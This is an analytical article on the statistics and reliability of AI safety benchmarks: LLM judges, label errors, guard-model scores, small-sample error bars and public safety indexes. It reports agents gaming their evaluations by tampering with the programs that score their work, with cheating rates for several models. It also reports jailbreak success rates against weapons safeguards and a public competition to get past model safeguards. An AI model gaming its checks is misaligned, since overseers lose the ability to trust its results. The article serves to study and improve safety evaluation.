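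In an invented example, an LLM judge grades 20,000 replies and marks 8.4% of them unsafe. An expert and the judge both grade another 500, drawn at random from the same source. The judge marks 40 of these unsafe. The expert disagrees about 16 of the 40 and finds two unsafe replies that the judge missed, so the expert marks 26 unsafe in all. The expert's rate minus the judge's is (26 − 40)/500, or −2.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate for the 20,000 replies is 8.4% − 2.8% = 5.6%.

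| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 20,000 replies | 8.4% | ±0.4, but biased |
| Expert alone, 500 replies | 5.2% | ±1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6% | ±1.7 |
| Version with a tuned weight | 5.4% | ±1.4 |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023) that adjusts how much weight the machine's grades get. The best weight in this example is 0.58. With that weight, 500 expert grades costing $2,500 give an estimate as precise as about 1,030 expert grades would give on their own.

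With many machine grades, the tuned version multiplies the value of each expert grade by about $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between expert and machine grades. In the example, $r^2$ is 0.53. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when $r^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use when $r^2$ is below 0.2.

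The possible gain is also limited. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased correction can help more than doubling the number of expert labels would. For a model that fails on 5% of prompts, this limit applies to any judge that is wrong about at least 5% of the replies. Many judges are wrong that often, since the ones in FORTRESS agreed with people only 89% of the time. As models become safer, judges will have to become more accurate to remain equally useful.

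### When the correction fails

The method requires a random sample, so GuardZoo's human labels, which cover only disputed items, would be unsuitable. A correction calculated from one developer's models may also be wrong for another's, because a judge can be stricter with some styles of reply than with others.

The experts must also grade without seeing the machine's answer, or the measured gap between their grades and the machine's may be too small. The bank employees who checked ExpGuardMix did see the machine's answers. The judge must be developed without using the expert-graded sample. If a team rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 500 expert grades, it will underestimate the judge's errors on other replies.

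Very small samples cause a different problem, because the team has to estimate the judge's quality from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method can then be worse than ignoring the judge. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of expert labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. A decent judge should exceed it, but the error bars may still be too narrow. In one of the paper's experiments with 20 labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

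Rare failures are even harder to correct for. Suppose an automatic judge always misses one type of harmful reply, which makes up 0.1% of all replies. If experts label a random sample of 500 replies, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of this type, and the correction would then leave the error in place. The estimated variance would not reflect the missed error either, because it is calculated only from differences between the judge's labels and the experts' labels in the sample.

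Checking mainly the recorded failures saves money in an audit and can also give a more precise failure rate. With a perfect judge of replies, the earlier set of 50,000 prompts with 2% mislabelled would produce about 3,400 recorded failures, 950 of them answers to harmless prompts. Checking 500 prompts drawn at random from the whole set would give a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, compared with about ±0.3 points for 500 drawn at random from the recorded failures, at the same cost. With an imperfect judge, experts would also need to check a random sample of the replies it passed to find failures it missed.

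*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating how many expert labels a study needs, so a team can find out before hiring anyone if its judge will save very few labels.

### Error bars for small evaluations

Many expert-checked tests have fewer than 100 items in each category, and with so few items the usual formula for the margin of error can give impossible results. If a model fails one of 17 prompts, the formula gives a range of −5% to 17% for its failure rate. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results, which never goes below zero and here runs from 1% to 27%.

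Arawjo advises against bootstrapping with fewer than 100 items. This popular method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results. In Arawjo's simulations it was overconfident almost everywhere, and when comparing two models on pass-or-fail items, no version reached the intended 95% coverage even with 100 items. A small sample may contain no examples of a rare failure, and resampling can't add any. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items and requires at least 15 human labels to correct a judge.

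Researchers often report high agreement between an automatic judge and people, then analyse the judge's grades as though people had given them. Arawjo found that this can produce false findings even when agreement is excellent. On five-point scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level usually described as "almost perfect". On pass-or-fail grades, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it. Agreement measures how often two sets of grades match, but a small error that consistently favours one model can still produce a false finding.

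Published error bars are often too narrow for other reasons as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If that applied to Trident-Bench, a reported margin of ±0.8 points should be between ±1.4 and ±2.1.

### Can ten prompts replace a benchmark?

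Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions, offers another argument for small tests. Each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the item's difficulty and $d_j$ its discrimination. An item reveals most about a model that has an even chance of passing it. An item that nearly every model passes reveals very little.

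*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The UK AI Security Institute, where two of the four authors work, published the study in August 2026. Among the 134 models with complete scores, three factors explained 77% of the variation in ability. The researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

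Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately, even if every label is correct. Mislabelled prompts would increase the gain from indiscriminate refusal.

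They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each item according to the model's earlier results. With about ten items, these tests estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92–0.94 with the full rankings, at 1–3% of the cost. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report savings of 80–99.9% on six benchmarks, judged by how well the short tests reproduced the full rankings.

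If 50 random items can roughly reproduce a benchmark's score, a few hundred prompts with expert-checked labels should be enough to place models on a broad scale from lenient to strict.

But the researchers could identify the informative items only after running the full benchmarks on many models, which took up to a million replies, so the studies don't show that experts could write only ten prompts. The chosen items may also be less useful for new models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or unusually distributed.

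A short test also uses the full benchmark's labels and is designed to reproduce its score, including any excess from mislabelled prompts. It might even contain a larger share of such prompts, because a harmless request labelled harmful can sharply separate strict models from lenient ones. Ten items also can't establish that failures are rare, since a model that passes all ten independent tests could still fail about a quarter of the time.

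The most useful application may be deciding which labels experts should check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. Three specialist votes per item would cost about $1,100 for all 75 items. A developer who ran such a test every week would reuse each expert label many times.

The designers of a short test still need to know what it measures. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026) examined HarmBench results for 81 models and found that a single ability explained them poorly. Assuming separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside longer texts and requests for copyrighted material predicted unseen results much better. A single ability worked better for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, possibly because their version of HarmBench left out the copyright prompts. It had 296 items, about as many as remain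 without those prompts. If an expert team divided 100 prompts among three such abilities, each would have only about 33, and a model with a perfect score on 33 prompts could still have a failure rate of almost 9%.

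## What the two kinds of benchmark report about the same systems, and which ones are used

If wrong labels matter as much as the formulas suggest, benchmarks labelled by different methods should sometimes give different results for the same system. The most detailed results for checking this come from Choi and colleagues, who ran 15 existing moderation tools and their own guard model, ExpGuard, on ExpGuardTest and eight older public test sets.

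They scored the tools by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall ($R$) is the share of harmful items that the tool flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tool that flags 100 prompts, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 harmful ones has a precision and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is also 80%. A tool that flags every prompt is useless, but it can still score quite well. If half the prompts in a test are harmful, it has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

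The next table gives F1 scores for seven of the 16 systems. The public averages cover six test sets for prompts and five for replies.

| System | Prompts, ExpGuardTest | Prompts, public average | Replies, ExpGuardTest | Replies, public average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 82.9 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 65.3 |
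| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 70.5 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 58.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.6 | 33.4 |

This is closer to comparing a model-labelled test with human-labelled ones than an expert-checked test with automatically labelled ones. Models labelled ExpGuardTest, and bank employees rechecked only the finance items. People without domain training labelled much of the public material, including WildGuardMix's test set and BeaverTails.

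WildGuard scores nearly the same on both kinds of test, a decent result for a guard model not trained specifically for finance, medicine or law. The match is partly luck, because its scores on the public prompt sets range from 70.7 on ToxicChat to 98.7 on HarmBench.

### Missed expertise or a different definition of harm?

OpenAI's moderation tool scores 36.7 on public prompts but 0.5 on ExpGuardTest, which means it flagged only about one harmful prompt in 400. Based on near-zero scores like this, Choi and colleagues consider such tools severely limited for specialist content.

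But unfamiliar vocabulary probably isn't the main reason. The tool scores 79.0 on OpenAI's own moderation test set and only 9.6 on HarmBench prompts, most of which a layperson would recognise as harmful. OpenAI designed it mainly to flag hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A request for help with misleading investors falls outside those categories, and training the tool on financial terms would not change that.

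Google's ShieldGemma has a similarly short list of harms. It scores 38.5 on medical prompts but 2.4 on financial ones, probably because its category for dangerous content overlaps more with medicine than with securities law.

Comparing Nvidia's two versions of Aegis-Guard is close to an experiment on how the definition of unsafe content affects scores. The defensive version labels doubtful content unsafe, and the permissive version labels it safe. Their scores differ by 0.4 points on public prompts and by 12.4 points on ExpGuardTest. Since the two versions presumably contain much the same financial and medical knowledge, most of the 12.4-point gap must come from how they classify doubtful content.

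A fairly small difference in definition can lower a guard model's score a lot. Suppose 15% of the prompts that a test labels harmful are harmful only under the test's broad definition, such as requests for routine medical information. A guard model that applied a narrower definition perfectly would have a recall of 85%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 92%, losing eight points even though it caught every prompt that its own rules forbid.

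There is also some evidence that guard models miss the meaning of specialist requests. Choi and colleagues disguised 480 harmful prompts from ExpGuardTest in several ways and found that some guard models flagged the disguised versions more often than the plain ones. The researchers suggest that these models missed the harm in the plain prompts and flagged the disguised ones for their odd form. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the models' rules allowed the plain requests.

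Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring each guard model only on prompts that both its own policy and the test's count as harmful. Differing definitions of harm seem to explain most of the near-zero scores, but either explanation could account for the gaps of about ten points among the better models.

### What machine-labelled domain data adds

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard several times, leaving out a different part of its training data each time. Without the machine-labelled prompts about finance, medicine and law, its score on ExpGuardTest prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, while its public average fell only from 85.7 to 85.1. Without the human-written prompts, its public average fell to 81.3 but its ExpGuardTest score stayed at about 93, so each set of prompts helped mainly on the tests that resemble it.

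The domain data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts, which is a good reason to use cheap machine labels in training. It is weaker evidence that ExpGuard has learned to recognise professional misconduct, because the same three models labelled the training and test prompts, so ExpGuard may partly have learned to predict those models' labels.

The experiment also removed the prompts and their labels together, so it can't show how much the labels contributed. Ferrao and colleagues' experiment on WildGuardMix better separated the two effects because they kept the prompts and changed only the labels.

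Removing the domain data lowered ExpGuard's score for grading replies only from 92.7 to 92.0, still 14.6 points above WildGuard's, so specialist knowledge can't explain most of that lead. One possible reason for it is that ExpGuard learned to distinguish the styles of the two models that wrote the compliant answers and the refusals.

Only the finance items in ExpGuardTest had an expert check, so they can be roughly compared with the unchecked medical and legal items. ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 9.3 points on finance prompts, 10.2 on medical and 6.6 on legal, so its lead on the checked items is between its leads on the unchecked ones. The seven guard models that other teams built from language models also rank in the same order in finance and medicine, except for a tie for first in finance.

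The finance results would probably stand out more if the experts had found serious problems with the machine labels. But the experts started from those labels and changed few of them, so this comparison can't show what they would have found by working from scratch.

### Specialised models on Trident-Bench

People with relevant coursework approved every prompt in Trident-Bench, but its published results date from 2025 and are now mostly of historical interest. Hui and colleagues tested 19 models and ran every prompt three times. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most reliably. Several models specialised for law or finance did worst, and DISC-LawLLM, Saul-7B-Instruct and FS-LLaMA often complied. Hui and colleagues report that the legal models tended to treat an improper request as a client's question and respond with workarounds or litigation strategies.

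These results don't show that specialising a model makes it less safe. Most of the nine specialised models were small, and the two best general models were commercial products whose developers had put far more work into safety training. DISC-LawLLM was trained in Chinese, so Hui and colleagues had to translate the prompts. Two other specialised models, AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca, did relatively well. A fairer test would compare each specialised model with the general model it was built from.

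Hui and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama Guard, and the newer one came close to GPT-4o. But Meta designed Llama Guard to classify text as safe or unsafe. It doesn't normally give advice, so it has little opportunity to give harmful advice.

There seem to be no published Trident-Bench scores for the leading models of late 2026. These models may well refuse nearly all of its prompts, since the prompts are explicit and have been public for over a year, but that is a guess.

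### Do hand-checked and machine-labelled tests rank systems alike?

The best way to isolate the effect of labelling would be to have specialists and models separately label the same prompts, then rank the same systems by each set of labels. Dorner and colleagues did something close to this with a general knowledge test, and the ranking changed considerably. No equivalent study of safety benchmarks seems to exist. At $5 per vote, three specialist votes on each of 1,000 prompts would cost $15,000, less than Hui and colleagues spent on annotation.

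Existing comparisons change too many things at once to isolate the effect of hand-checking. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores differed significantly between subject areas as well as between models. If a hand-checked set about medicine and a machine-labelled set about fraud rank models differently, the subject could be the reason. The test's purpose matters too. In the item response theory study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of harmless requests.

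Choi and colleagues' scores allow a rough calculation of how well the tests' rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the systems in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The calculation excludes ExpGuard because its builders also made one of the tests.

| Comparison | Guard models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuardTest and public average, prompts | 7 | 0.86 |
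| ExpGuardTest and public average, replies | 11 | 0.58 |
| Finance and medical parts of ExpGuardTest, replies | 11 | 0.85 |
| Finance and legal parts of ExpGuardTest, replies | 11 | 0.91 |

Rankings from the expert-checked and unchecked parts of ExpGuardTest agree more closely than rankings from ExpGuardTest and the public sets. This suggests that how a team defines harm and writes its items affects the ranking more than a light expert check does. However, with only seven or eleven systems, one unusual result can change the measured agreement considerably. The defensive version of Aegis-Guard, for instance, ranks first for replies on ExpGuardTest and eighth on the public sets.

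A system also tends to do well on a test made by its own builders. BeaverDam, a classifier from the team behind BeaverTails, scores 89.9 on BeaverTails replies, the highest of any system, but between 58 and 72 on the other four public sets. Developers choosing a guard model should give little weight to its score on a test from the same team, no matter who labelled the items.

### What developers reported in 2024

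A benchmark's labels matter only if somebody uses the benchmark. Röttger and colleagues found that, by March 2024, evaluators had tested state-of-the-art models on only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project to run the same safety tests on many models, cites this finding.

Kaiyom and colleagues also checked which of 24 prominent models had published results on five well-known safety benchmarks. They found full results for only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark combinations (14%). For another nine, they found results only for an earlier version of the model. Eight of the 24 models had at least one full result.

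The five benchmarks ranged from SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, to BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,492 questions generated by filling in templates. Researchers or crowdworkers wrote the source material for all five, so developers in 2024 weren't really choosing between specialist review and automatic labelling. Developers had published no comparable safety results for most models. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran all five tests on all 24 models themselves, using language models to grade the replies in four.

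### Two public comparisons in December 2026

Independent firms now publish much broader comparisons, two of which launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that covers 56 models and combines four public benchmarks with one the firm developed.

The index uses both kinds of benchmark. One component is based on FORTRESS, whose prompts come from experienced red teamers. Another is based on OR-Bench, a set of requests meant to be harmless that language models wrote and screened. This division is reasonable because wrongly approving a prompt about a weapon is more serious than including a slightly dubious question in the harmless set. Mistakes in the harmless set still affect the score, since a model loses points for rightly refusing a harmful request that was included by mistake.

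Artificial Analysis asked industry partners which harms concerned them most and started with those that almost everyone condemns. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, as well as data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Excluding disputed subjects, like excluding disputed prompts, makes the labels more reliable but gives specialists less to add. A law firm could learn from the index whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but not whether it protects client confidences.

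The index's score is an average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If refusals made up two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would get 67 out of 100. The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it means that the scores reflect how the models are accessed as well as the models themselves.

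The 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by contrast, come from the security company's own machine learning researchers, and the company keeps the test items private. Training in machine learning alone doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a reply about chemistry is dangerous, so it would be useful to know which specialists, if any, checked each benchmark.

The tracker has results for recent models, unlike ExpGuardTest and Trident-Bench. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

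Some of the newer tests don't need harmful prompts. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

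Repeated runs give a more precise result for each scenario, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample of the tasks people give to agents. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A model that cheated in none of the 25 could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios. The test clearly separates GPT-6.2 Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but it can't reliably distinguish models whose scores differ by a percentage point or two.

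### A very large sample of attacks

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In its November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, more than any panel of specialists could write. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%), and the success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least.

The 5.7 million attempts are far from independent, though. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did, averaging 133 successes each. A few participants probably sent a large share of the messages, and skill evidently varied widely.

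The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who took part. A competition with more skilled participants could produce a much higher rate for the same models. A large number of attempts helps in comparing models only if similar people attack each one.

### Leaked prompts

If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's prompts, the model can do well on them without being safer on other prompts. Builders of knowledge tests can publish the questions and keep the answers secret. Keeping the answers secret doesn't work for a set of harmful prompts, because the right answer is nearly always to refuse, so the builders have to keep the prompts private.

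Four of the five parts of Artificial Analysis's safety index come from public benchmarks. In October 2026, the firm announced that tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of its separate index of model capability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also removed public questions from its own knowledge test. The safety index is new, and adding more private tests to it would make sense once developers start to advertise their scores on it.

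Scale AI, the company behind FORTRESS, includes private prompts in its public ranking of models. A safety index could do the same and report the public and private scores separately, so that users could spot a model trained on the public prompts.

Private prompts have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check the labels. When Gray Swan tests a commercial model, the prompts usually pass through the developer's servers, so they aren't entirely secret from the company with the most to gain from training on them.

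### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when most leading models score so well that it no longer separates them. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford database of test results for 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated. That rating applies to a version that makes all 400 requests directly. The original HarmBench also disguises the requests and uses a different classifier to grade the replies, so two developers who both report a "HarmBench score" may have run quite different tests.

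For its capability index, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its knowledge test and revised ambiguous or wrong ones. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions from that exam. A physics question that every model answers correctly is of little use in a capability test. Safety testers have less reason to remove easy prompts, because a request for a weapon that every model refuses can still show when a new version has lost that safeguard.

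Label errors matter more as a benchmark saturates. Suppose 1% of its prompts are harmless but mislabelled as harmful, and a model answers 95% of them. If the model also answers 5% of the harmful prompts, the mislabelled prompts account for about 16% of its recorded failures. If it answers only 0.5% of the harmful prompts, they account for about 66%.

The need for accurate labels therefore grows as models improve, but it also becomes cheaper to have specialists check the recorded failures. A set of 20,000 prompts with a recorded failure rate of 1.4% would produce 280 failures, and having a specialist check each one once would cost 1,400 dollars.

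### What a good score supports

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, guidance published in November 2026, defines a safety evaluation by whether the model's reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It includes innocently meant requests with risky answers, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Labeling the prompt helps little in these cases because the question is harmless, so a specialist is most useful for checking the answer.

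Anthropic also points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The company uses such tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, so a flawed benchmark could affect a release decision.

The biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) makes a more general argument in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, which compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments and asks what each measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, if treated cells contain less of a protein, they may be producing less of it or breaking it down faster, and a sound measurement of the amount doesn't settle which.

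A model that picks the right answer from four options may not be able to produce it without seeing them. A model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Batalis doesn't see this as a criticism of evaluations, since no single experiment has to answer every question. Stating what one test leaves unanswered helps researchers choose the next.

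A low harmfulness score on Trident-Bench means only that two LLM judges rated a model unwilling to help with some 2,600 short, explicit requests. The reviewers' votes support the further claim that those requests would break professional rules. Even perfect labels would provide no evidence about long conversations, subtle requests or whether a user would have acted on the advice.

*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model from tests of what people can do with it. The second kind might measure whether access to a model raises an attacker's chance of success, and whether the attacker's expertise changes the result. Such tests need human participants as well as prompts, whether the prompts are checked by hand or labelled by machine.

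### Benchmark scores and harm in deployment

There seems to be no published evidence that scores on either kind of benchmark predict how much harm a model causes once people use it. Companies have started to measure misuse in real conversations, but they haven't compared those measurements with benchmark scores for a range of models.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one such method at Anthropic. After each reply, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation, including what kind of harm it might involve and how urgently a person should review it. The assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show how much misuse both systems miss.

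Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues also mention a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. In such a case, an attacker may split the work into many steps that each look ordinary. A benchmark of single requests cannot represent this, however carefully experts have checked it.

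Simply comparing safety scores with recorded misuse could also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues note that better coding and reasoning make each new model more useful to malicious people. A new model might refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still be involved in more attacks, because more attackers want to use it. Safety scores and recorded misuse could then rise together across several models, even if refusals were preventing harm.

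Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing models within one company. They would need a common monitoring system, counts of attempted and successful misuse, and specialists who reviewed a random sample of conversations without knowing which model had replied. They could then test whether a hand-checked benchmark predicted the success rate of attempted misuse better than a machine-labelled one. But only the companies have the conversations, and privacy rules would limit what they could share with outside specialists.
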